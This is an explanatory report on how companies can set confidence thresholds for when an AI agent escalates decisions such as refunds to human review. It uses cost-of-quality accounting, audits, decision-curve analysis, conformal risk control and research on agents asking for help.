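A checkpoint before payment protects the money but not the work already done. If a wrong plan wastes $30 of work, a $4 plan review is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong plan exceeds 4/30, or 13%, even if the final check would catch every bad payment. Faulty plans seem to be common among failures. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. In those runs, returning the agent to an earlier state would only have made it repeat the mistake.

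However, some problems can't be seen at the planning stage. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured information in programming and database tasks and let agents ask for it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had just the task description. A plan review would probably miss many of these gaps too.

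Reviewing the finished result provides the most evidence, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. It suits work that takes effect only after approval, such as a report or a code change. For a payment, a company might review the plan when the plan is unusual or the work is expensive, and always consider a review before the agent sends the money.

### When agents ask

A clarifying question is a small escalation in which the agent asks for a missing fact and keeps the task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the timing of these questions matters. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points, in more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

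| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 |
| Input data, tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 |
| Input data, coding tasks | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a lot at the start but almost not at all by the middle. On the coding tasks, even a late answer was much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of model and task in each row. A third set of tasks showed no clear effect of when the agent learned the goal.

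When agents could choose when to ask, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Newer models are much better at this. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80 and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6. Training agents to ask also helps. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to weigh the value of an answer asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and made the right choice about whether to ask in 84% of cases.

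*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often leveled off or fell as agents asked more questions. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. If each interruption cost $1, the difference would save about $2 per task.

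## How can the losses be estimated in practice?

The escalation rule needs a figure for the error loss, c_e, and most companies don't have one. Picking the most accurate model and a cutoff that looks sensible doesn't avoid the problem. Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, accept that error losses can be hard to estimate, but say that not choosing a value only appears simpler. Comparing models on accuracy alone sets the relative loss from errors to zero, because a wrong answer then counts the same as no answer. In customer support, misdirecting a customer is usually worse than passing them to a person.

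A company can make a first estimate by grouping the agent's actions by type of error, deciding whose losses count, tracing what follows each error, and then assigning a loss and a frequency to each consequence.

### From an error to a loss

Errors with similar consequences belong in the same group. A refund agent can pay too much, refuse a valid request, or pay a stranger who has taken over an account. Overpayments and wrongful refusals can have separate thresholds, because one can happen only when the agent is about to pay and the other only when it is about to refuse. An account takeover may look like an ordinary refund, so the loss from takeovers has to be included in the average loss for payments.

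Choosing whose losses to count can matter as much as any measurement. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending, where a bad loan mainly hurts the lender and a wrongly refused loan mainly hurts the applicant; Taguchi would count both losses.

Suppose the agent refuses a valid $50 refund. The figures here are invented.

| What happens next | Chance | Company loses | Customer loses |
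|---|---|---|---|
| The customer complains and gets the refund | 70% | $20 | $10 |
| The customer gives up | 20% | $0 | $50 |
| The customer gives up and stops buying | 10% | $120 | $50 |
| Average | | $26 | $22 |

With a $4 review, the threshold for refusing a refund is 1 − 4/26, or 0.85, if the company counts only its own losses, and 1 − 4/48, or 0.92, if it counts both.

The table ignores the $50 that the company keeps when a customer gives up. If the company subtracted this gain, its average loss would fall to $11 and the threshold to 0.64, so it would review fewer refusals partly because it profits from the mistakes. Subtracting everyone's gains would, oddly, make an overpayment count as no loss, since the customer gains what the company loses. A workable policy is to count both the company's and the customer's losses and ignore gains that nobody was entitled to.

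Tracing a loss figure to its source can be very simple. King and Nayak assume that a manufacturer gives a free replacement for each defective item a customer returns, so they treat passing a bad item as twice as costly as rejecting a good one. This leaves out the customer's time and any lost business, but readers can see where the number comes from, and anyone who disagrees can add the missing losses.

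### The four quality costs

Quality engineers sort these costs into four standard categories. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, describes cost of quality as a way to find out how much of an organization's resources go to preventing poor quality, appraising quality, and dealing with internal and external failures. Basu (2023), in *Quality and Operational Excellence*, credits Feigenbaum with defining the categories in 1956.

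| Category | Example for a refund agent | Place in the escalation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Giving the agent access to order records | None |
| Appraisal | Reviewing an escalated refund | c_r |
| Internal failure | Correcting a wrong refund that a reviewer caught | Subtract from c_e |
| External failure | A wrong refund that goes out | c_e |

The rule excludes prevention costs because the company pays them whether or not the agent escalates a particular case. Prevention still belongs in the budget, since better records may save more than better thresholds.

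Internal failure needs a small correction to the formula. If a reviewer catches an error, the company avoids c_e but pays c_i to put the action right. Escalating is then cheaper when

c_r + (1 − p) × c_i < (1 − p) × c_e

which gives

p < 1 − c_r/(c_e − c_i)

If correcting a $40 refund error takes two minutes at $1 a minute, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 1 − 4/38, or 0.895. This adjustment matters more when catching an error saves little of the work of fixing it.

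### Records of past errors

A company can start with its own records of refunds, rework, incidents and claims. For each known error, it adds up the money paid out, the staff time and any later claims. The people who deal with the consequences should check the list of costs, since they know about work that never gets recorded.

Lost business can be estimated by comparing customers who experienced an error with similar customers who didn't. If 14% of the first group leave in the year after the error and 10% of the second group leave over the same period, the error accounts for at most about four departures per hundred customers. If a customer is worth $300 in future profit, that adds at most about $12 to the average loss per error. The true loss could be lower because some customers who run into errors may already have been having trouble and would have left anyway.

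An experiment can avoid part of this difficulty. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day randomized test of a new customer-support agent against the bot it was meant to replace. Experts found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions and 25.9% of the old bot's. The rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours was 28.9% with the new agent and 34.1% with the old bot. If fewer errors explained the whole 5.2-point difference in repeat contacts, dividing it by the 16.6-point difference in errors gives about 0.3 extra contacts per error. This estimate is rough because the two systems differed in other ways, but it includes customers who came back without reporting an error.

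For errors that vary in size, Taguchi's shortcut needs data at only one point, the specification limit, where complaints supply it. Maghsoodloo and colleagues advise including every relevant loss to society at that point. Suppose an agent tells customers when a technician will arrive. Complaints and rebookings show that a visit two hours early or late costs an average of $30. Then

k = 30/2² = 7.5

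An error of one hour in a visit's estimated time costs $7.50, and an error of half an hour costs about $1.90. If a $4 review would remove the error, the agent should escalate when the standard deviation of its estimate is above √(4/7.5) hours, or about 44 minutes.

The shortcut produces a loss for every size of error, even those for which the company has no data. In one of Maghsoodloo and colleagues' examples, a cable that breaks in use causes a loss of $5,000. They assign this loss to a cable with the minimum strength of 1,400 psi and assume that the loss is inversely proportional to the square of the strength. A cable of 2,500 psi then has a loss of $1,568, although it is far stronger than it needs to be and may never break. *Manufacturing conformity assessment through Taguchi's quality loss function* proposed using Taguchi's curve in quality-cost reports, but acknowledged that a number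 of problems had to be solved first.

The main weakness of records is that they contain only errors somebody noticed. Customers complain when they get too little but usually keep quiet when they get too much. Claims can also arrive months after the error, when the company may already be using a different model.

### Random audits and the selective-labels problem

Reviewers learn the truth about the cases they see, which are mainly the ones the agent escalated. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this difficulty. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants.

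D'Amour faced the same problem while advising a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether the software was right when it was stricter than the human loan officers, but not when it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applications, and the software would have approved 100 of those. A default costs $1,000, and turning away a good borrower costs $200. If all 100 would have defaulted, relying on the software would cost $100,000 more than relying on the officers. If all 100 would have repaid, it would cost $20,000 less. D'Amour reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved in 2025 that this is the narrowest possible range without further assumptions. A randomized trial of two lending policies can narrow the range, because each policy approves some applicants whom the other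 refuses.

A company that runs a refund agent is usually in a better position than a court or a lender, because it can pay someone to check whether the agent was right about a completed refund. As with recalibration, it needs a random sample of the cases the agent handled alone, because the error rate among escalated cases may be ten times higher.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports a similar audit. Experts reviewed 722 segments of the new agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The company's acceptance limit was 5%, so the agent passed. An audit like this measures how often errors happen, but the company still has to find out how much loss each one causes.

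In a purely random audit, people spend most of their time checking correct actions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes methods for choosing which AI decisions people check so that the remaining error rate stays near a target, even if the AI's confidence isn't calibrated. On four data-labeling problems, the error rates generally stayed close to the target. The method that saved the most human work slightly exceeded the target on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

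To estimate losses, a company can audit some kinds of case more often than others, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection. Suppose 50 of 5,000 refunds went to accounts whose password had changed that week. The company could audit all 50, plus a random 150 of the other 4,950. It would count each error in the first group once and each error in the second 33 times, because each audited refund in the second group represents 33. This takes the same work as auditing a random sample of 200, but is certain to include every refund with this warning sign.

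### A worked estimate

The following example is invented. A company's agent has handled 5,000 refund requests without review. An auditor examines a random 200 of them and finds 6 errors. Two of the errors are wrongly refused requests, and for these the auditor uses the average losses from the earlier table.

| Error | Company loses | Customer loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid the same refund twice | $45 | $0 | $45 |
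| Paid after the return period had ended | $62 | $0 | $62 |
| Refunded too much for shipping | $9 | $0 | $9 |
| Sent the money to an expired card | $16 | $12 | $28 |
| Refused a valid request | $26 | $22 | $48 |
| Refused a valid request | $26 | $22 | $48 |
| Average | $30.67 | $9.33 | $40.00 |

The error rate is 6/200, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method for small counts, runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. Among all 5,000 requests there are probably about 150 errors, but there could be as few as 70 or as many as 320.

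The average loss is $240/6, or $40. With a $4 review, the threshold is

τ = 1 − 4/40 = 0.90

If the company counted only its own losses, the threshold would be 0.87. If it had relied only on complaint records, it would probably have missed the first three errors, because those customers had no reason to write in.

By Deming's rule, the error rate determines whether to review all of these refunds, although it doesn't appear in the formula for τ. At a 3% error rate, the expected loss is $1.20 per refund, well below the $4 cost of a review. Even at 6.4%, it is $2.56. The audit costs about $800.

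Six errors are a small sample for estimating an average. If losses roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the average loss runs from about $20 to $60, which puts the threshold between 0.80 and 0.93. That range would be good enough for a first version, but losses often don't follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the auditor had also found one mishandled account takeover, with a loss of $2,000. The seven errors would then total $2,240, so the average loss per error would rise from $40 to $320 and the threshold from 0.90 to 0.9875. The expected loss per refund would be $11.20, and the company would start reviewing every refund because of one case.

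Now suppose that exactly one of the 5,000 refunds was such a takeover, along with 150 ordinary errors at $40 each. The true average loss is

(150 × $40 + $2,000)/151 = $53

and the right threshold is about 0.92. A random audit of 200 has only a 4% chance of including the takeover. It will usually miss it and suggest a loss near $40, and occasionally catch it and suggest one near $320. Neither is close to $53, and a second audit of the same size would have the same problem.

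The company should therefore estimate rare, expensive errors separately. It can take their frequency from a much longer period, such as 12 known cases in the last 60,000 refunds, and their cost from incident files. Victims of a takeover usually report it eventually, so these records are more complete than those for small overpayments. The company can then add the cost of these errors to the average, weighted by how often they occur.

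### Asking people directly

Some losses, such as a customer's distress or damage to the company's reputation, don't appear on an invoice. A company can estimate them by asking the people responsible how many reviews they would accept to prevent one error.

Doctors answer a similar question when they use decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for judging medical tests and prediction models. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor should recommend a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. At a 10% risk, nine biopsies are unnecessary for each cancer found, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

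For refunds, the same answer would be ten reviews for each error caught, or τ = 0.90. The wording of the question changes the threshold slightly. Ten reviews in total means nine needless ones and one useful one, so c_e is ten times c_r. If a manager would accept ten *needless* reviews, the total is eleven and the threshold is 0.91.

People may find it hard to name a number. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from risks where the answer is obvious, such as 1% and 99%, and moving inward until the doctor is no longer sure of the answer. A manager could do this with real refund cases, starting with one that is almost certainly right and one that is almost certainly wrong.

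A rough range for the losses is often enough. In one invented study, 10 of every 100 men with a raised result on a first blood test have high-grade cancer. A second test finds 4 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 men. The net benefit is the number of cancers found minus the number of unnecessary biopsies, with the biopsies first divided by how many are as bad as one missed cancer. That divisor is 9 for a doctor with a 10% threshold, so the second test has a net benefit of 4 − 9/9, or 3, and a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9, or 0.

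| Risk at which the doctor would do a biopsy | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy for everyone | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy after a positive second test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | −12.5 | 1.8 |

The two policies are equally good at a threshold of about 7%. Doctors who would choose thresholds of 10% and 20% can still agree to use the test. Similarly, if a group of refunds has an 8% error rate, managers only need to decide whether preventing one error is worth more than 12.5 reviews. They don't need an exact figure for the error loss.

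The main weakness is that the answers are opinions. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio behind the threshold as typically subjective and varying between clinicians and between patients. People may also answer an abstract question differently from how they would act in a real case. Hardly anyone can reliably judge whether a takeover is as bad as 300 reviews or 700, so the method works better for moderate ratios.

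### Inferring losses from past choices

A company can also infer the losses from what its staff already do. A team that escalates when confidence is below 0.90 acts as if the loss from an error were ten times the loss from a review.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this approach under the name inverse decision theory. An observer sees a series of yes-or-no decisions and knows the probability that "yes" was right in each case. A person who minimizes expected loss says yes whenever that probability is above a threshold, and the observer can infer from the threshold how the person weighs a wrong yes against a wrong no.

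They show that a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, can be reduced to a single number. For escalation with a perfect reviewer, the extra cost of escalating a right action is c_r, and the extra cost of acting on a wrong one is c_e − c_r. The number is the first divided by the sum of both:

c_r/(c_r + c_e − c_r) = c_r/c_e

The person should escalate when the chance of an error is above this ratio, which is the simple rule again.

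Uncertain cases reveal more about people's priorities than clear ones. Laidlaw and Russell use the example of a traveler who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would order a quarantine, so the decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently. Similarly, almost any manager would approve a refund that is 99.99% certain and check one that is 50% certain, so only decisions near a manager's threshold show where it lies.

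They also prove how many decisions are enough. To find the threshold to within ε with 95% confidence, an observer needs about

3.7/(density × ε)

where the density measures how many cases fall near the threshold and equals 1 if cases are spread evenly over all probabilities. For a refund threshold, an ε of 0.02 takes about 185 decisions. If cases near the threshold are only a tenth as common, it takes about 1,845.

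For takeovers, a threshold estimate that is off by 0.02 would be useless, because a threshold of 0.978 implies a loss of about 45 reviews and one of 0.998 implies 500. Estimating the threshold to within 0.001 takes about 3,700 decisions even if cases are evenly spread, and the implied loss could still be anywhere from 333 to 1,000 reviews. Past choices are therefore a poor guide to the losses from the most harmful errors.

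People don't always use all the available information. An emergency doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who knows what information the doctor uses can still recover the losses from about the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know, halving the error can take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the probabilities are known and that people minimize expected loss, and they acknowledge that neither is reliably true.

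A threshold can also reflect something other than the loss from an error. If a team took 0.90 from a software default, the loss can't be inferred from it. If reviewers are short of time, a team may set the threshold no higher than 0.80 because each review displaces another one worth $4. If a review itself costs $4, a threshold of 0.80 implies an error loss of $20 without counting the displaced review, and $40 counting it.

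An accuracy target can imply a surprisingly low loss for each error. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that with a cutoff of 0.53, automated answers were 95% accurate and covered 62% of the work. However, the 95% is an average over all the accepted answers. If the score is calibrated, an answer just above the cutoff is right about 53% of the time, so accepting it makes sense only if the loss from an error is no more than about twice the loss from a review.

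Despite these problems, past choices are useful for finding inconsistencies. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating the losses separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. A company could do the same for different groups of customers. If reviewers seem to treat a wrong refund to a business customer as five times worse than one to a private customer, managers can ask whether they intended that policy.

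### Published cases

Very few published cases from 2025 and 2026 describe an organization setting an agent's escalation rule from measured costs. The closest is *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of content moderation by researchers at the company Zefr and two Israeli universities. They based the cost of an error on the projected loss of future business when undetected errors drive customers away. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on held-out cases, and kept the one with the lowest cost.

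On a test set where GPT-4o mini made 150 errors, they report a cost of $38 for their method, compared with $132 for the best simpler method and $127 for trusting the model every time. However, their formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error, because it adds the error cost for every mistake that gets through and also subtracts it for every mistake a reviewer catches.

The published totals imply that the method escalated about 100 of the 150 errors. Counting each loss once, the 50 missed errors cost about $42.30 and the 148 reviews about $80.20, for a total of about $122.50. That is less than 4% below the cost of trusting the model every time, though still much better than the best simpler method, which would cost about $219. The possible savings are small because a review costs almost two-thirds as much as an error. Even a system that escalated exactly the 150 errors would spend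 about $81 on reviews.

The double counting also affects the threshold. With calibrated confidence, the simple rule gives 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, while the published formula gives 1 − 0.64/2, or 0.68. The researchers also acknowledge that they used fixed costs, although real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

Other recent work does not measure the loss from an error. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* recommends a higher accuracy target when errors are hard to reverse, as in a patient's record, and a lower one for labeling support tickets. Lonkar defines the loss from accepting a document automatically, the loss that remains after review, and the review cost, but leaves measuring them to later studies. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, leaves to future research a cost model that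 includes wrong changes to a company's records.

Manufacturers may be less far ahead in estimating losses than their formulas suggest. When King and Nayak published their model of inspection errors in 2023, they were still waiting for survey data on its core parameters.

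## What if the losses are uncertain, disputed or catastrophic?

An estimate of the error loss can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In the invented refund audit, six errors were consistent with an average loss from $20 to $60. For ordinary errors, misjudging the loss by that much does little harm, but very large losses and losses that fall on other people are harder to handle.

### What a wrong estimate costs

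In another invented example, a review costs $4, an error costs $40 and the reviewer is perfect. The agent's chance of being wrong varies from case to case, with every value between 0 and 20% equally common. The agent should escalate when that chance is above 4/40, or 10%. It then handles half of the cases itself, at an average expected loss of $2, and escalates the other half at $4 each, for an overall average of $3 per case.

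If the company has the wrong figure for the error loss, the agent escalates at the wrong point:

| Error loss the company assumes | Agent escalates when its chance of error is above | Share reviewed | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 0% | $4.00 |
| $30 | 13.3% | 33% | $3.11 |
| $40 (correct) | 10% | 50% | $3.00 |
| $80 | 5% | 75% | $3.25 |
| $160 | 2.5% | 88% | $3.56 |

A company that assumes $80 reviews every case with a 5% to 10% chance of error, and the agent should have handled those itself. They make up a quarter of all cases. Reviewing one wastes almost nothing near 10% and $2 near 5%, so the average waste is $1 on a quarter of the cases, or $0.25 per case overall. If the threshold were twice as far from the right place, twice as many cases would go the wrong way and the average waste on each would double. The penalty therefore grows with the square of the distance:

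extra cost = ½ × density × c_e × (distance between the thresholds)²

The density measures how many cases lie near the threshold. Here it is 1/0.2, or 5, so the extra cost in dollars is 100 times the squared distance. The same reasoning justifies Taguchi's quadratic loss close to the target.

Overestimating the loss was the less harmful mistake because the break-even chance of error is c_r/c_e. Doubling c_e lowers it from 10% to 5%, but halving c_e raises it from 10% to 20%. The second shift is twice as large, which makes the penalty four times as large.

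This would reverse if the agent's cases were bunched just below the break-even point. Needlessly reviewing a case between 5% and 10% wastes $1 on average, and failing to review one between 10% and 20% costs an extra $2 on average. Overestimating is worse when the first range holds more than twice as many cases as the second. If 60% of cases were in the first range and 10% in the second, assuming $80 would waste $0.60 per case and assuming $20 would waste $0.20. Overestimating is also worse than the table suggests if the extra reviews tire the reviewers or lengthen the queue.

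### Averages and rare disasters

A company that is uncertain about a loss can often use the average of its estimates. If two managers estimate the loss from an error at $20 and $80, and the estimates are equally credible, the expected loss of acting is (1 − p) × $50 and the threshold is 0.92. Averaging the managers' thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 instead would give 0.875, which is too low.

The average loss is enough for a risk-neutral company, meaning one that considers a single loss of $1 million just as bad as 25,000 losses of $40. A small firm that would go bankrupt after losing $1 million should count the bankruptcy as part of the loss.

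The average loss is also the hardest figure to estimate when a few errors cause most of the losses. Suppose most wrong refunds cost $40, but a few expose customers' data and cost $1 million.

| Share of errors that cost $1 million | Average error loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $140 | 0.971 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,040 | 0.996 |

The company would need to see about 3,000 errors without a disaster to rule out the last row with 95% confidence. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time would have to handle about 100,000 refunds to make that many errors.

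Sometimes losses have no stable average. If the smallest loss is $10 and losses ten times as large are always ten times as rare, losses between $10 and $100 add about $23 to the average, and so do losses between $1 million and $10 million. The average is about $69 if losses stop at $10,000 and $138 if they stop at $10 million. It depends mostly on the largest loss the company believes possible, and the company has the least data on losses that large.

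### Limits instead of costs

Some methods set a limit instead of assigning a loss to errors. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note that costs are hard to state when errors and rejections have different physical units, such as injuries and hours of work. They compare Chow's cost-based rule with two alternatives. One lets the system handle as many cases as possible while keeping its average loss on them below a target. The other fixes the share of cases the system must handle and minimizes the loss on them.

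They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule. The system acts on a case when its expected loss is below a cutoff and rejects the case when the expected loss is above it. If many cases lie exactly at the cutoff, the system may have to choose among them at random to meet the limit.

A single cap on rejections can affect some kinds of case much more than others. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a standard method with an overall cap of 30% on a dataset in which one class made up only 8% of cases. The method assumed equal error costs, and it rejected 73% of the rare class. Their method caps rejections in each class separately. With both caps at 30%, it rejected 28% of the rare class and correctly identified 83% of the rare cases it accepted, compared with 26% for the standard method. The tests used small,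 old datasets. The method also still depends partly on a judgment about costs, because Guan and colleagues set a lower cap for a class when errors in that class were worse.

Every limit implies a price. If the agent escalates when its chance of error is above some cutoff, it behaves as though an error cost $4 divided by that cutoff. For the refunds with error chances spread evenly from 0 to 20%, the prices are:

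| Limit | Agent escalates when its chance of error is above | Error loss this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Review at most 25% of cases | 15% | $27 |
| At most 5% of unreviewed actions wrong | 10% | $40 |
| At most 2% of unreviewed actions wrong | 4% | $100 |

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for a similar conversion, from a pair of rejection thresholds to "equivalent" costs.

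The implied loss can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the company keeps the 5% limit and then gives the agent an equal number of simple refunds that it never gets wrong. These bring the error rate over all cases down to 5%, so the limit now allows the agent to act on everything, including refunds with almost a 20% chance of error. The implied loss has fallen from $40 to $20, although a wrong refund does as much harm as before.

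### Conformal risk control

A limit on errors is only useful if the company can be sure that the agent meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to cap the expected loss on the next case without assuming that the agent's confidence is calibrated. Applied to escalation, the company takes n past cases with known answers and works out what the agent's errors would have cost at each possible threshold. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

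(total loss on the n past cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest loss a single case can cause and α is the cap. Adding B amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible.

The proof requires the past cases and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is the average over all of them. Because its actual loss can't exceed B, the chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one the company would pick if it knew all n + 1 outcomes. The expected loss therefore stays within the cap, provided that a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

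The 1,000 invented refunds used to recalibrate the agent's confidence illustrate the method. With a $40 error loss and a cap of $1 per case, the total loss on the past cases can be at most $961, which allows 24 errors. Acting at a stated confidence of 96% or more would have produced 32 errors, compared with 8 at 98% or more, so the company must use the stricter cutoff and review the 300 cases in between. The agent is wrong in 8% of those cases, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $4/0.08, or $50. The $1 cap therefore contradicts the company's own figure of $40.

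The larger the possible loss, the more past cases the company needs. For account takeovers, with a B of $2,000 and a cap of $4 per case, the term B/(n + 1) exceeds the cap until the company has 499 past cases, even if the agent got all of them right. With a B of $10 million, the company would need about 2.5 million cases. If it can't name a largest loss, the method gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of past cases. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of tumor pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Because the limit applies to an average, low losses on easy cases can also offset high losses on hard ones.

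The original guarantee fails if a stricter threshold can increase the loss, which could happen when reviewers are worse than the agent at some cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its guarantee instead on stability, which roughly means that adding one case barely changes the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still work if there are enough past cases relative to the number of thresholds the company tries. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid version of the method. The improved version still assumes exchangeable cases, which a company can't rely on after a model update or once fraudsters have learned what the agent approves.

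A company still has good reasons to state a limit. An auditor can check whether 5% of actions were wrong, but not whether an error costs $40. People who would never agree on the price of an error may agree on an acceptable error rate, and a regulator or a customer's contract may impose one. A limit on reviews may just reflect how many reviewers the company has. But the company should work out the implied price whenever it sets a limit, and again when the mix of cases changes.

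### When a person must always approve

For the most harmful errors, the formula gives a threshold that no agent can show it has reached. Imagine an agent that can restart a pressurized production line. A wrong restart costs $10 million and an engineer's review costs $100, so

τ = 1 − 100/10,000,000 = 0.99999

By the earlier formula, n restarts without an error give an estimated error rate of 1/(n + 2), so acting without review is worthwhile only when

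c_e < (n + 2) × c_r

After 1,000 correct restarts, the right-hand side is about $100,000. Any action whose error loss is clearly above that should require a person's approval, whatever confidence the agent states. The company doesn't need to know whether the accident would cost $10 million or $100 million, so the rule works even when the loss is very hard to estimate.

Mandatory approval may still not be enough. If one in 1,000 proposed restarts is wrong and the engineer catches half of those, the remaining expected loss is $5,000 per restart. A second reviewer or a physical safety lock would cost much less, and it may be better not to let the agent restart the line at all.

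*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over the whole run.

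Their first result is negative. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The positive result needs further assumptions:

- Advice carries over between similar situations, and the added risk from reusing it is at most proportional to how different they are.
- The agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this set is simple enough to learn from.

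Under these conditions, as the run gets longer, the algorithm's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls toward zero. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

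The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The number of questions also grows quickly with the complexity of the situations. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if it takes ten. An agent that reads emails and invoices faces far more variety than that, so the result is more useful as a design principle than as a practical guarantee. The principle is that an agent should ask when a case is unfamiliar, even if it has high confidence in its answer.

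The agent in that paper only has to stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work where some errors are permanent. Its example is an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trying one to find out which is which could lock in the low reward, so the agent needs someone to ask.

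### Should harm to other people have a price?

Many people would object to pricing an accident at $10 million if part of the loss is a worker's injury. The company saves money when it skips a review, but the worker bears the risk and never agreed to it. Paying the worker afterward may not make up for the injury. On this view, harms to third parties limit what a company may do, and it is wrong to weigh them as costs against an engineer's time.

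The usual reply is that any fixed rule involves the same trade-off implicitly. If the company sets the threshold at 0.999 and a review costs $100, it is treating the accident as no worse than 1,000 reviews, or $100,000. Managers who find that figure shocking have a reason to raise the threshold, which they would have missed without the calculation. Even mandatory approval involves a trade-off, because somebody decides whether the engineer spends two minutes or twenty on each case.

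The reply shows that companies can't avoid the trade-off, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to make it alone. A high price doesn't give the worker a say, and a company that sets the price has an incentive to set it low. It seems reasonable to let the people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, set a minimum standard, and to use prices only to decide how far to exceed it. Stating the implied price still helps, since it gives outsiders a figure to dispute.

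The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum standard for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard its output, and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't set a confidence threshold or require a person to approve every action. It comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

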